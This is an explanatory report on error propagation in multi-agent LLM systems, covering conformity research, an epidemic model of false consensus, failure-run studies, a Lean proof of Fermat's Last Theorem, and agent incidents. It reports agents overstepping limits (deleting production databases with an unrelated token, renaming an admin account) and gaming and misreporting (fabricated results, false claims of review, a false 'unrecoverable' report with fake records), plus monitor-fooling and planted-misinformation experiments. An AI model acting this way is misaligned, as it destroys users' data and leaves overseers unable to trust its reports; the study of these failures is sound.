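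One reason agents come to agree on a false statement is that they defer to the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models seven peers and varied how many of them opposed a wrong answer. When no peer opposed it, models with up to 4 billion parameters accepted it 27.8% of the time, and models with at least 27 billion accepted it 7.1% of the time. A single dissenting peer made the larger models a little less likely to conform. The smaller models behaved as if they were following the majority. Their rate barely changed until about half the peers disagreed, and with four dissenters it was 3.5%.

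Telling agents to prioritize correctness has not made them less likely to abandon right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents whose instructions promised a payoff for correct answers switched to wrong ones about as often as they did without that promise, and in many cases more often.

An agent that changes its answer may still hold the information behind its old one. Ni (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of four models as they gave in to a unanimous majority, and found signs of the intermediate fact behind their original answers. A unanimous result can therefore overstate how far the agents' own reasoning agrees. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8% when Ni hid its earlier answer from it. In the running-sum task, hiding the history helped because it kept the model from seeing its own mistakes.

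However, many changes of answer are improvements. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied groups of five GPT-4o agents and found that when at least one peer was right, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, after allowing for how much support an agent's first answer already had. But letting agents read each other's full reasoning as well as their answers used 57% more tokens and did not change the accuracy of the majority vote, which stayed at 77.35%.

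### A model of how a false statement spreads

In most working systems, agents not only vote but also take one another's outputs as inputs, so a false statement can spread from agent to agent. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to this process.

Their model follows one false statement through a group that works in rounds. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. Repeating the statement in order to reject it doesn't count. The model then needs three things:

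- the transmission probability β, which is the chance that one agent's use of the statement leads a reader to adopt it in the next round
- the recovery rate δ, which is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round, for example because it checked a source
- the network A, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else.

Write s_i(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t. An agent avoids adopting it from a particular neighbour j with probability 1 − β·s_j(t), and avoids adopting it from anyone with the product of those probabilities. Hence

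s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π(1 − β·s_j(t))],

where the product Π runs over the agents that i reads. The first part covers an agent that had already adopted the statement and keeps it. The second covers an agent that had not, and picks it up from at least one neighbour. The average of s_i across the group is the spread of the statement. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as a spread that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds in a row.

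While only a few agents have the statement, the equation simplifies. Each round multiplies the spread by about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A), so it grows at first if

β·ρ(A) > δ.

The network's spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how quickly the number of routes a message can take grows from one round to the next. If every agent reads four others, the number of routes quadruples each round, so ρ is 4. In a star, four workers read only the hub, and the hub reads all four. A message at the hub can go to any of the four workers, but from each worker it can only return to the hub. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two rounds, and ρ is 2.

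### A worked example

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a decentralised group of five agents who all read each other, and got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If one of the five adopts a false statement, such as the wrong pack size, it still holds the statement after one round with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of agents holding the statement is then 0.975 + 4 × 0.37 = 2.455, so the expected share rises from 20% to 49%. It reaches 78% and 92% in the next two rounds. It then levels off at about 97%, because few agents are left to adopt the statement and each agent that holds it has a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round.

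Here β·ρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. The recovery rate is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no recovery rate would prevent the early growth. Even if every agent forgot the statement after each round, each would first pass it to 1.48 others on average. With two agents that read each other, ρ is 1, and a recovery rate above 0.37 would make the statement die out.

For a group of five, it would be more effective to make agents slower to accept unsupported statements, or to have each agent read the output of fewer others. At a recovery rate of 0.2, β would have to fall below 0.05. These figures are averages, and in a single run the statement can still fail to spread by chance. The chance that none of the other four agents adopts the statement in the first round is 0.63^4, or 16%.

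The condition can't show that a one-way chain is safe. If each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is 0 because every route ends at the last agent, and the formula predicts no growth for any β. But the statement can still pass down the chain to the agent that writes the final answer, as the wrong pack size did in the clinic's order. A low ρ means only that agents don't keep reinforcing the statement in a loop, and a single pass can be enough to ruin the result.

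### How well the model fits

| Who reads whom (five agents) | ρ | β | δ | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with a central hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The model closely reproduced the measured curves, but those came from a harmless test in which Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected once the codeword appeared in its output. The values of β therefore measure how readily agents copied text. A codeword can't be false, so agents had no reason to correct it, which may be why the recovery rates are close to zero. When the researchers fitted the model to runs with planted false claims, recovery rates were again no higher than 0.02, but the fit was much looser.

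The researchers also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Several groups included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the notice from spreading. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false statement planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. The threshold formula doesn't account for this difference because it uses the same β for every link, whereas workers may accept a supervisor's instructions more readily than a supervisor accepts a worker's report.

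Ordinary mistakes may also spread more slowly than planted ones. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents built on different models discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Each unsupported claim led to an average of 1.08 further adoptions, just above the one needed for a claim to keep spreading. In networks with a few highly connected agents, the average was 1.21. When Jamshidi added checks against outside sources and gave less weight to unreliable agents, the overall average fell to 0.81, and the share of claims that were false fell from 11.8% to 7.2%.

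Planting false statements shows how errors spread, but not where they begin in everyday use. Another team analysed 95 failed runs to study their origins.

### Recording where a claim came from

An agent that reads the same claim in four messages can't tell whether it has four sources or one. Xie and colleagues tried to solve this by recording provenance, meaning where each statement came from and what evidence supports it. Their software sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. It compares each claim with a record of those already confirmed, and then does one of three things:

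- If the confirmed claims support it, the software passes it on.
- If they contradict it, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
- If they do neither, the software either checks the claim against outside evidence or passes it on marked as unverified.

An unverified claim never joins the confirmed record, however many agents repeat it.

In tests of three increasingly strict modes, the false statement stayed out of the final result in an average of 89%, 93% and 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. The strictest mode used 57,610 tokens for each usable clean result, compared with 21,227 for the fastest mode and 12,749 for self-review.

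Running the checks without blocking anything made little difference, with only 3.1% of runs ending clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. In one framework, the fastest mode kept just 58% of runs clean in one of the tests. The software checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company with outdated reference data would probably do worse, because the software would confirm false claims and block true ones.

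### Comparing ways to organise the agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how the structure of a group affects its work. They tested 260 configurations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five architectures. Each architecture had the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a group had less than an agent working alone.

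In the independent architecture, agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised architecture, agents debate until they agree. In the centralised architecture, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. The hybrid architecture adds to this some direct contact between the workers.

| Architecture | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
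|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is trace-level amplification, an estimate of how much extra work results from coordination failures, based on the text that agents produce while they work. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed more than half the tasks. The last column shows the rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's rate, calculated here from the average completion rates. Independent agents failed 18% more tasks than the single agent, and groups with a coordinator failed about 1% more. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

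The independent agents never read each other's work, so they couldn't pass errors to one another. Their errors remained because the system didn't compare their outputs, even by a vote. The three architectures with some form of cross-checking made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while the independent one made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. Agents working alone left out needed information in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised groups.

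Once the researchers accounted for other features of each system, error amplification had no detectable effect on task success, but the test was weak because it used a single amplification value for each architecture across all the tasks. Whether the task could be divided mattered more. On financial analysis, a centralised group did 80.8% better than one agent, because its members could look into filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task set in Minecraft, independent agents did 70.0% worse than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps, while a group used much of its budget dividing up work that had to be done in order. Overall, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

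The equation that Kim and colleagues derived to predict success explains a little over a third of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). It was better at ranking architectures, and its top-ranked architecture was the best one for 87% of those configurations. It did worse with three newer models. It ranked the hybrid architecture first for all three, but a centralised or decentralised group was best. The finding with the strongest statistical support was that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks.

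### When each agent holds part of the truth

Sometimes agents have to talk because none of them has all the facts. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (August 2026), Yan, Yue and colleagues tested this with 120 short stories in which characters move an object around. In one, a turnip goes from a pantry to a box, to a bottle, and back to the pantry. Five agents play the characters, and each knows only the moves its character saw. Together they have enough information to work out where the turnip is.

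The researchers ran each story twice with each of three models, once with every agent honest and once with a false account from one of the two agents who saw the last move. The false account might, for example, invent a further move back to the bottle. The researchers then counted the votes of the remaining four agents, who were honest in both versions. At least three of these four chose the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs but only 14.17% of the runs with a false witness.

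No group had a correct majority before receiving testimony, so the correct answers depended on communication. Most of the gap between the honest runs and the others appeared as soon as the agents read the testimony, and three rounds of discussion widened it. Discussion raised the share of correct majorities by about 11 percentage points in the honest runs, and raised the share of majorities for the false location by about 16 points in the others. The second witness told the truth in every run, but even among agents whose statements drew on both accounts, fewer than 45% voted for the correct location.

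In a further test with GPT-5.5, the false witness testified and then left before the discussion. A majority of the remaining agents were right in 37 of 120 stories, compared with 93 when the departing witness had said nothing useful. At the end, 273 statements by honest agents still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of those statements accepted it. The testimony therefore did damage even though the witness was not there to defend it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that honest agents can also keep and relay false information when an agent receives it and nobody intends to deceive.

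Adding three observers with no evidence of their own cut majorities for the false location by 90%, but it also reduced majorities for the right one. The observers made the groups more cautious without helping them find the answer. This caution is still useful where a wrong decision does more harm than no decision. All three models ran with little or no written reasoning, and they might have compared the accounts more carefully if they had reasoned more.

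Yan and colleagues recommend that developers separate first-hand evidence from repetition and check whether sources are independent. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent record what changed its stored conclusions and the evidence for each change, so that a reviewer can see whether ten agreeing agents had ten separate sources. Such a record is easiest to keep when one organisation runs every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation's agents increasingly deal with those of its suppliers and customers, and that some of the resulting failures are beyond the controls of any single organisation.

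## Ninety-five failed runs: where the errors began and why they were not corrected

In a test set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

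Wang and colleagues at Villanova University open their November 2026 study with this run. Two of the results the agent received showed what had gone wrong, but it reacted to neither. An analyst would typically record that the agent got stuck, which describes how the run ended but leaves out the renamed account and the misdirected message. The researchers studied 95 other failed runs, from six systems in which several agents work together, to learn where such failures begin, what carries the error forward, and why nothing stops it.

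### How the study worked

Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions written for AI assistants. Twenty-nine of these used Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of "experts" for each question. The last seven runs came from a smaller collection that includes programming tasks.

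For each run, an annotator read the complete record and filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important field was the origin, the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure. Other fields covered how the error spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether anyone flagged a problem, and what happened next. In the Alex Turner run, the origin is the decision to rename the account, the error is the agent's assumption that Alex has received the question, and the failure is the missing server.

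A separate copy of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, annotated each run. Claude had to cite a specific step for every entry about timing so that readers can check it, but the researchers have not yet measured how often people would agree with Claude's answers.

One outside comparison was possible because people had already labelled each Who&When run with its decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the error's origin within one step of that label in 52 of the 88 runs. Its origin was earlier than the label, by one step or more, in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the agents acted on at the labelled step. In most of the 11 runs where it was later, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different one caused the failure. The comparison supports the findings about timing more than those about the type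 of mistake, which was the hardest part of the form to fill in.

### Where the errors began

Errors in the Who&When runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, which would be about step 6 of a 33-step run. The failure came a median of 67% of the run later, so the agents usually had plenty of time to notice the error.

| How the failure began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
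| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its connection | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

In some fabrications, the agent claimed to have looked something up or verified it when it had done neither. In others, it used placeholders, such as the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" in place of a real access key. The tool then reported success, which made an invented input look like a genuine result.

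Fabrication started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent but only 7% in Magentic-One, the other main system. A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong before any work began, mostly because the manager gave its group of experts a garbled version of the question or a different question altogether, so they could fail without making any mistakes themselves.

In 74 of the 95 runs, later steps reused the wrong state. Often, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. Fabricated facts typically reached the final answer within five steps, while misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps, though only ten runs began with one.

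### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 32 of them, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of these, the agent never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

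That verifier's failure was common. In 44 runs, a verifier checked the work and approved something wrong, but the check it should have made varied. In 16 of these runs, the underlying mistake was a fabrication, so the verifier should have asked for a source. In six, it was a corrupted handover, so the verifier should have compared the task with the user's original request. Telling verifiers to be more careful would not specify which check to make.

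A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), most often by the agent that had made the mistake or by its coordinator. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", but nobody followed it up. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the wrong state, though four removed part of it.

Magentic-One shows why a new plan often fails to help. Its coordinator keeps a progress record and can detect when the group is stuck in a loop. It then changes the next action but keeps the assumption that caused the loop, so the loop returns in another form. Suppose the clinic's system finds that no wholesaler has 300 boxes in stock. It could split the order between two wholesalers, which solves the stock problem but still delivers ten times too many tablets. To correct the order, the system would have to recheck the pack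 size, and a stock shortage gives it no reason to do that.

The zero understates how often agents correct their errors, because the researchers studied only failed runs. If an agent had removed the wrong state in time, its run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Duan and colleagues, who also studied successful runs, found that agents repaired about half of their errors.

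Some runs also stopped before the agents could do anything more. A simple text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection found that 26 crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. These counts don't depend on Claude's judgement.

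### Why restoring an earlier state would seldom have been enough

Software can save copies of an agent's state and restore one after a failure. According to the annotations, restoring the state from just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault. In the other four, the error had already reached information shared with other agents.

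Restoring a saved state also requires someone to know that the run has gone wrong, and where. Saved copies don't detect errors, which is probably why the annotations list them among the useful checks in only one run. Finding the right step is hard even after a run has failed. Wang and colleagues cite a test on the Who&When runs in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. In the Alex Turner run, restoring the agent's memory also would not have changed the account's name back.

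### What successful runs add

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study that, unlike the Villanova sample, includes successful runs. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 tasks; 1,184 runs failed and 610 succeeded. An AI model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels, with high agreement between the two reviewers.

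In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, while the typical failed run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, an agent that was building a website tried to move into the folder holding the repository. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save the finished site to the repository.

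In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill explained 32.8%. This result, which is based on different tasks and on human judgement, fits the Villanova finding that wrong decisions often came despite adequate information.

Agents also made errors in the successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Visible warning signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where these signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones.

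Part of that gap may come from how Zhao and colleagues counted responses. In failed runs, they counted only those that came before the point after which the agent never recovered. That point typically fell around step 12, and in many runs it came before the first visible sign. Easier tasks probably also gave clearer signs. Even so, the comparison makes it harder to argue that the failed runs just lacked warnings.

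After the point of no recovery, the agents in 24% of failed runs kept repairing the wrong problem. These repairs took up 39% of all wasted steps, more than any other behaviour. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts, so a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis.

In the coding study, agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these inventions began at or after the point of no recovery. In the Villanova runs, by contrast, fabricated facts often started the failure. In either case, an agent's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that it has.

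### Which checks could have reached the errors

For every run, the Villanova annotator listed each kind of check that could have both detected the error and acted on it, then chose the most direct one.

| Check | Could have reached the error | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task terms fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
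| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule that stops a run without progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Automatic tests | 21% | 8 runs |

The Alex Turner run shows how these checks differ. Task terms that ruled out changes to user accounts would have exposed the first harmful action. Re-checking the environment would have meant opening the sent message and reading the recipient's name. A rule against waiting indefinitely would have prevented most of the 81 turns but wouldn't have revealed why nobody answered.

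Checking provenance was the most direct safeguard because so many failures began with a fabrication. A system that refuses to store a claim without a source would have rejected most of these fabrications immediately. An independent judge could have caught more errors, but usually only after the false claim was already in use.

Nobody reran the agents with any of these checks in place, so the percentages are judgements about what might have worked. The annotator also knew that each run had failed and could look back over all of it. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge without those advantages by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asking whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it was given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. It was right in 82% of its alarms,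 but it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no recovery.

This test shows why the 74% should not be read as a detection rate. It also supports settling the task terms at the start, because a judge needs to know what the agent was supposed to do. When the monitor had the requirements, its detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%.

A judge also has to look at different evidence than the agent it is judging, or it may join a false consensus. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. They also cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In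 four-fifths of those runs, the agents either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files.

In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent touched a system outside the test, and no agent changed one in any run, so the study can't show what happens to an error after a payment has gone out or a message has arrived. No people took part in the runs either, which makes the figure for human review especially speculative. Both collections date from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

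### A case where a program checks every step

Most of these failures went unnoticed for many steps because nothing tested the intermediate results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that testing only the final result becomes less useful as tasks get longer. In formal mathematics, a separate program can check every step.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running on one of Anthropic's models wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The agents followed a simplified form of his argument and wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. They finished in 11 days. According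 to Anthropic, the only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do next.

The finished proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong and nothing checked them, the compounding formula gives a 5% chance that all would be right. Lean made the task feasible by rejecting invalid proofs, so agents could make many mistakes without any of them entering the result.

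Lean did not keep the agents organised, however. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each agent could see which statements still needed a proof and what depended on them.

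False statements still appeared in the tree. An agent can prove statement A by assuming statement B before B has been proved. If B is false, the work on A may be wasted, but Lean will never accept a proof of B, so the theorem at the top of the tree stays unproved rather than being wrongly accepted.

To save time, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. The second review was an independent check because the agent calculated a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. It found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma. Even if both reviewers had missed the mistake, Lean would still have kept the false lemma out of the final result.

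Prove2Me checks each proof separately against the statements it depends on, so the team did not rely on the platform's "Proved" label. They recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. They also ran two outside programs. One confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which matters because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The other rechecked the logic with separately written software.

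In November, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof with general programming tools and a shared database. The work took 28.7 hours, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). These agents had a newer model, an outline and 47 lemmas from the earlier work, so the two runs cannot be compared directly. They did not need Prove2Me, but every result again had to pass Lean's check before it counted.

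Such a check is possible because mathematicians can state the goal exactly before work begins, and because the file contains everything needed to decide whether a proof is valid. Rerunning the check takes far less work than finding the proof, and a rejected attempt harms nobody. The agents could fail thousands of times in private and publish only the proofs that passed.

Few decisions about people or events meet these conditions. In the clinic's case, someone has to look at the box, or at a reliable record of it, to learn how many tablets it holds. Checking a person's income for a given month also requires facts from outside the file, and the records of those facts may be late, incomplete or wrong. People may even disagree about the goal, since a rule about who deserves support can treat someone unfairly even when it is applied perfectly. Programs can check parts of such work, such as whether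 totals match or a payment stays below a limit. For the rest, a system needs new evidence from the world before it acts, and it may get only one attempt.

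## Coding agents that deleted live databases

An agent that deletes a company's live database may have no chance to correct the mistake. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them.

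### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, published the sequence of events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

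To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password when one program sends commands to another. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any command, including deletion. The agent sent one command to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depend on, and all of it was gone in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same command deleted them too. The newest copy that Crane could find was three months old.

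When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules against destructive commands that it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can write a plausible account of a mistake from the record alone, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it. Like the clinic's pack size, the assumption that the volume belonged only to staging was plausible but wrong, and it triggered no error message.

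### What Railway recovered

Crane told Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS resumed service using the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept billing them.

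The data had survived. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored it on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab later explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen.

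Detection took only minutes, and most of the disruption came from the wait for someone with access to the off-site copies to use them. It is unclear from Crane's statements why that took so long. In his post he quotes an early reply from Cooper, but he later said Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, and an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

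Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could restrict a token. Crane wrote that customers could not limit one to particular commands, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replied that they could limit one to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, though he conceded that Railway's set-up process made this the easiest choice. A token limited in this way might not have saved the database, because custom web addresses usually belong to the live service, so a token for managing them would probably have covered the live environment, including its volume. The command would have failed if the token had only allowed changes to web addresses.

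### A false report at Replit

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted live data and then misinformed its user about the damage. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the investor Jason Lemkin had been building an application with the agent for eight days and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives. It also created 4,000 false user records and told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. According to the security vendor WitnessAI, the deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent had orders to change nothing, and the agent also fabricated test results.

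Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data by hand. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known which recovery options existed. Either way, a user who believes the data can't be restored has no reason to try, and may start rebuilding it from other sources, which takes longer. Restoring an old copy gets harder with every hour of new work, because that work has to be merged with it. Copies also expire, so if a host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, a user who believes a false report for two days permanently loses data that one attempt would have restored.

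False records can delay discovery of the damage, since a table full of plausible users looks intact to anyone who only counts the rows. Huang writes that the agent created the records to cover the damage, but no one can establish a motive from the records alone.

At PocketOS, a misleading screen had much the same effect as the agent's statement at Replit. In both cases, the useful check was to query the system that held the copies or to attempt the recovery.

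Newer models seem to misreport their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that its staff chose because they can lead a model to make false claims, such as saying it has tested something. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a web search but the search tool was missing, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

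### An outage at Amazon and a $50,000 loop

In December 2025, one service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

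Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions someone works under), and said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, citing the Financial Times, adds that Kiro inherited those permissions, so the change did not trigger the usual sign-off by several people.

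The two accounts are largely compatible. The role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe its decision to do so. Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. It also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to avoid blaming the tool. The newspaper's sources are anonymous.

An accounting agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that a financial-services company had set the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger and let it write directly to the billing databases. The agent encountered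 a corrupted value, and when the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, it tried one correction after another.

The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at an average cost of about $3.33 each. Someone who responded to a billing alert after ten minutes would already have faced a bill of more than $8,000.

### Permission for a task, harm from the sum

Huang argues that people authorise agents at a different level from the one at which the consequences occur. A user gives permission for a task in ordinary language, such as building a database. The agent does the work through single commands, and the safeguards check each command separately, but the harm depends on the commands' combined effect. In Huang's example, a user could approve 47 commands in a row without knowing what they would do together.

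The accounting loop fits this description best, because each call was cheap and permitted, and a check that looked at each call separately would probably have passed all 15,000. PocketOS fits it less well, because one command did nearly all the damage and a check on that command alone would have been enough to prevent it. But the steps before it looked harmless, since coding agents search files and use tokens all the time, and nothing compared the deletion with the routine job Crane's firm had given the agent.

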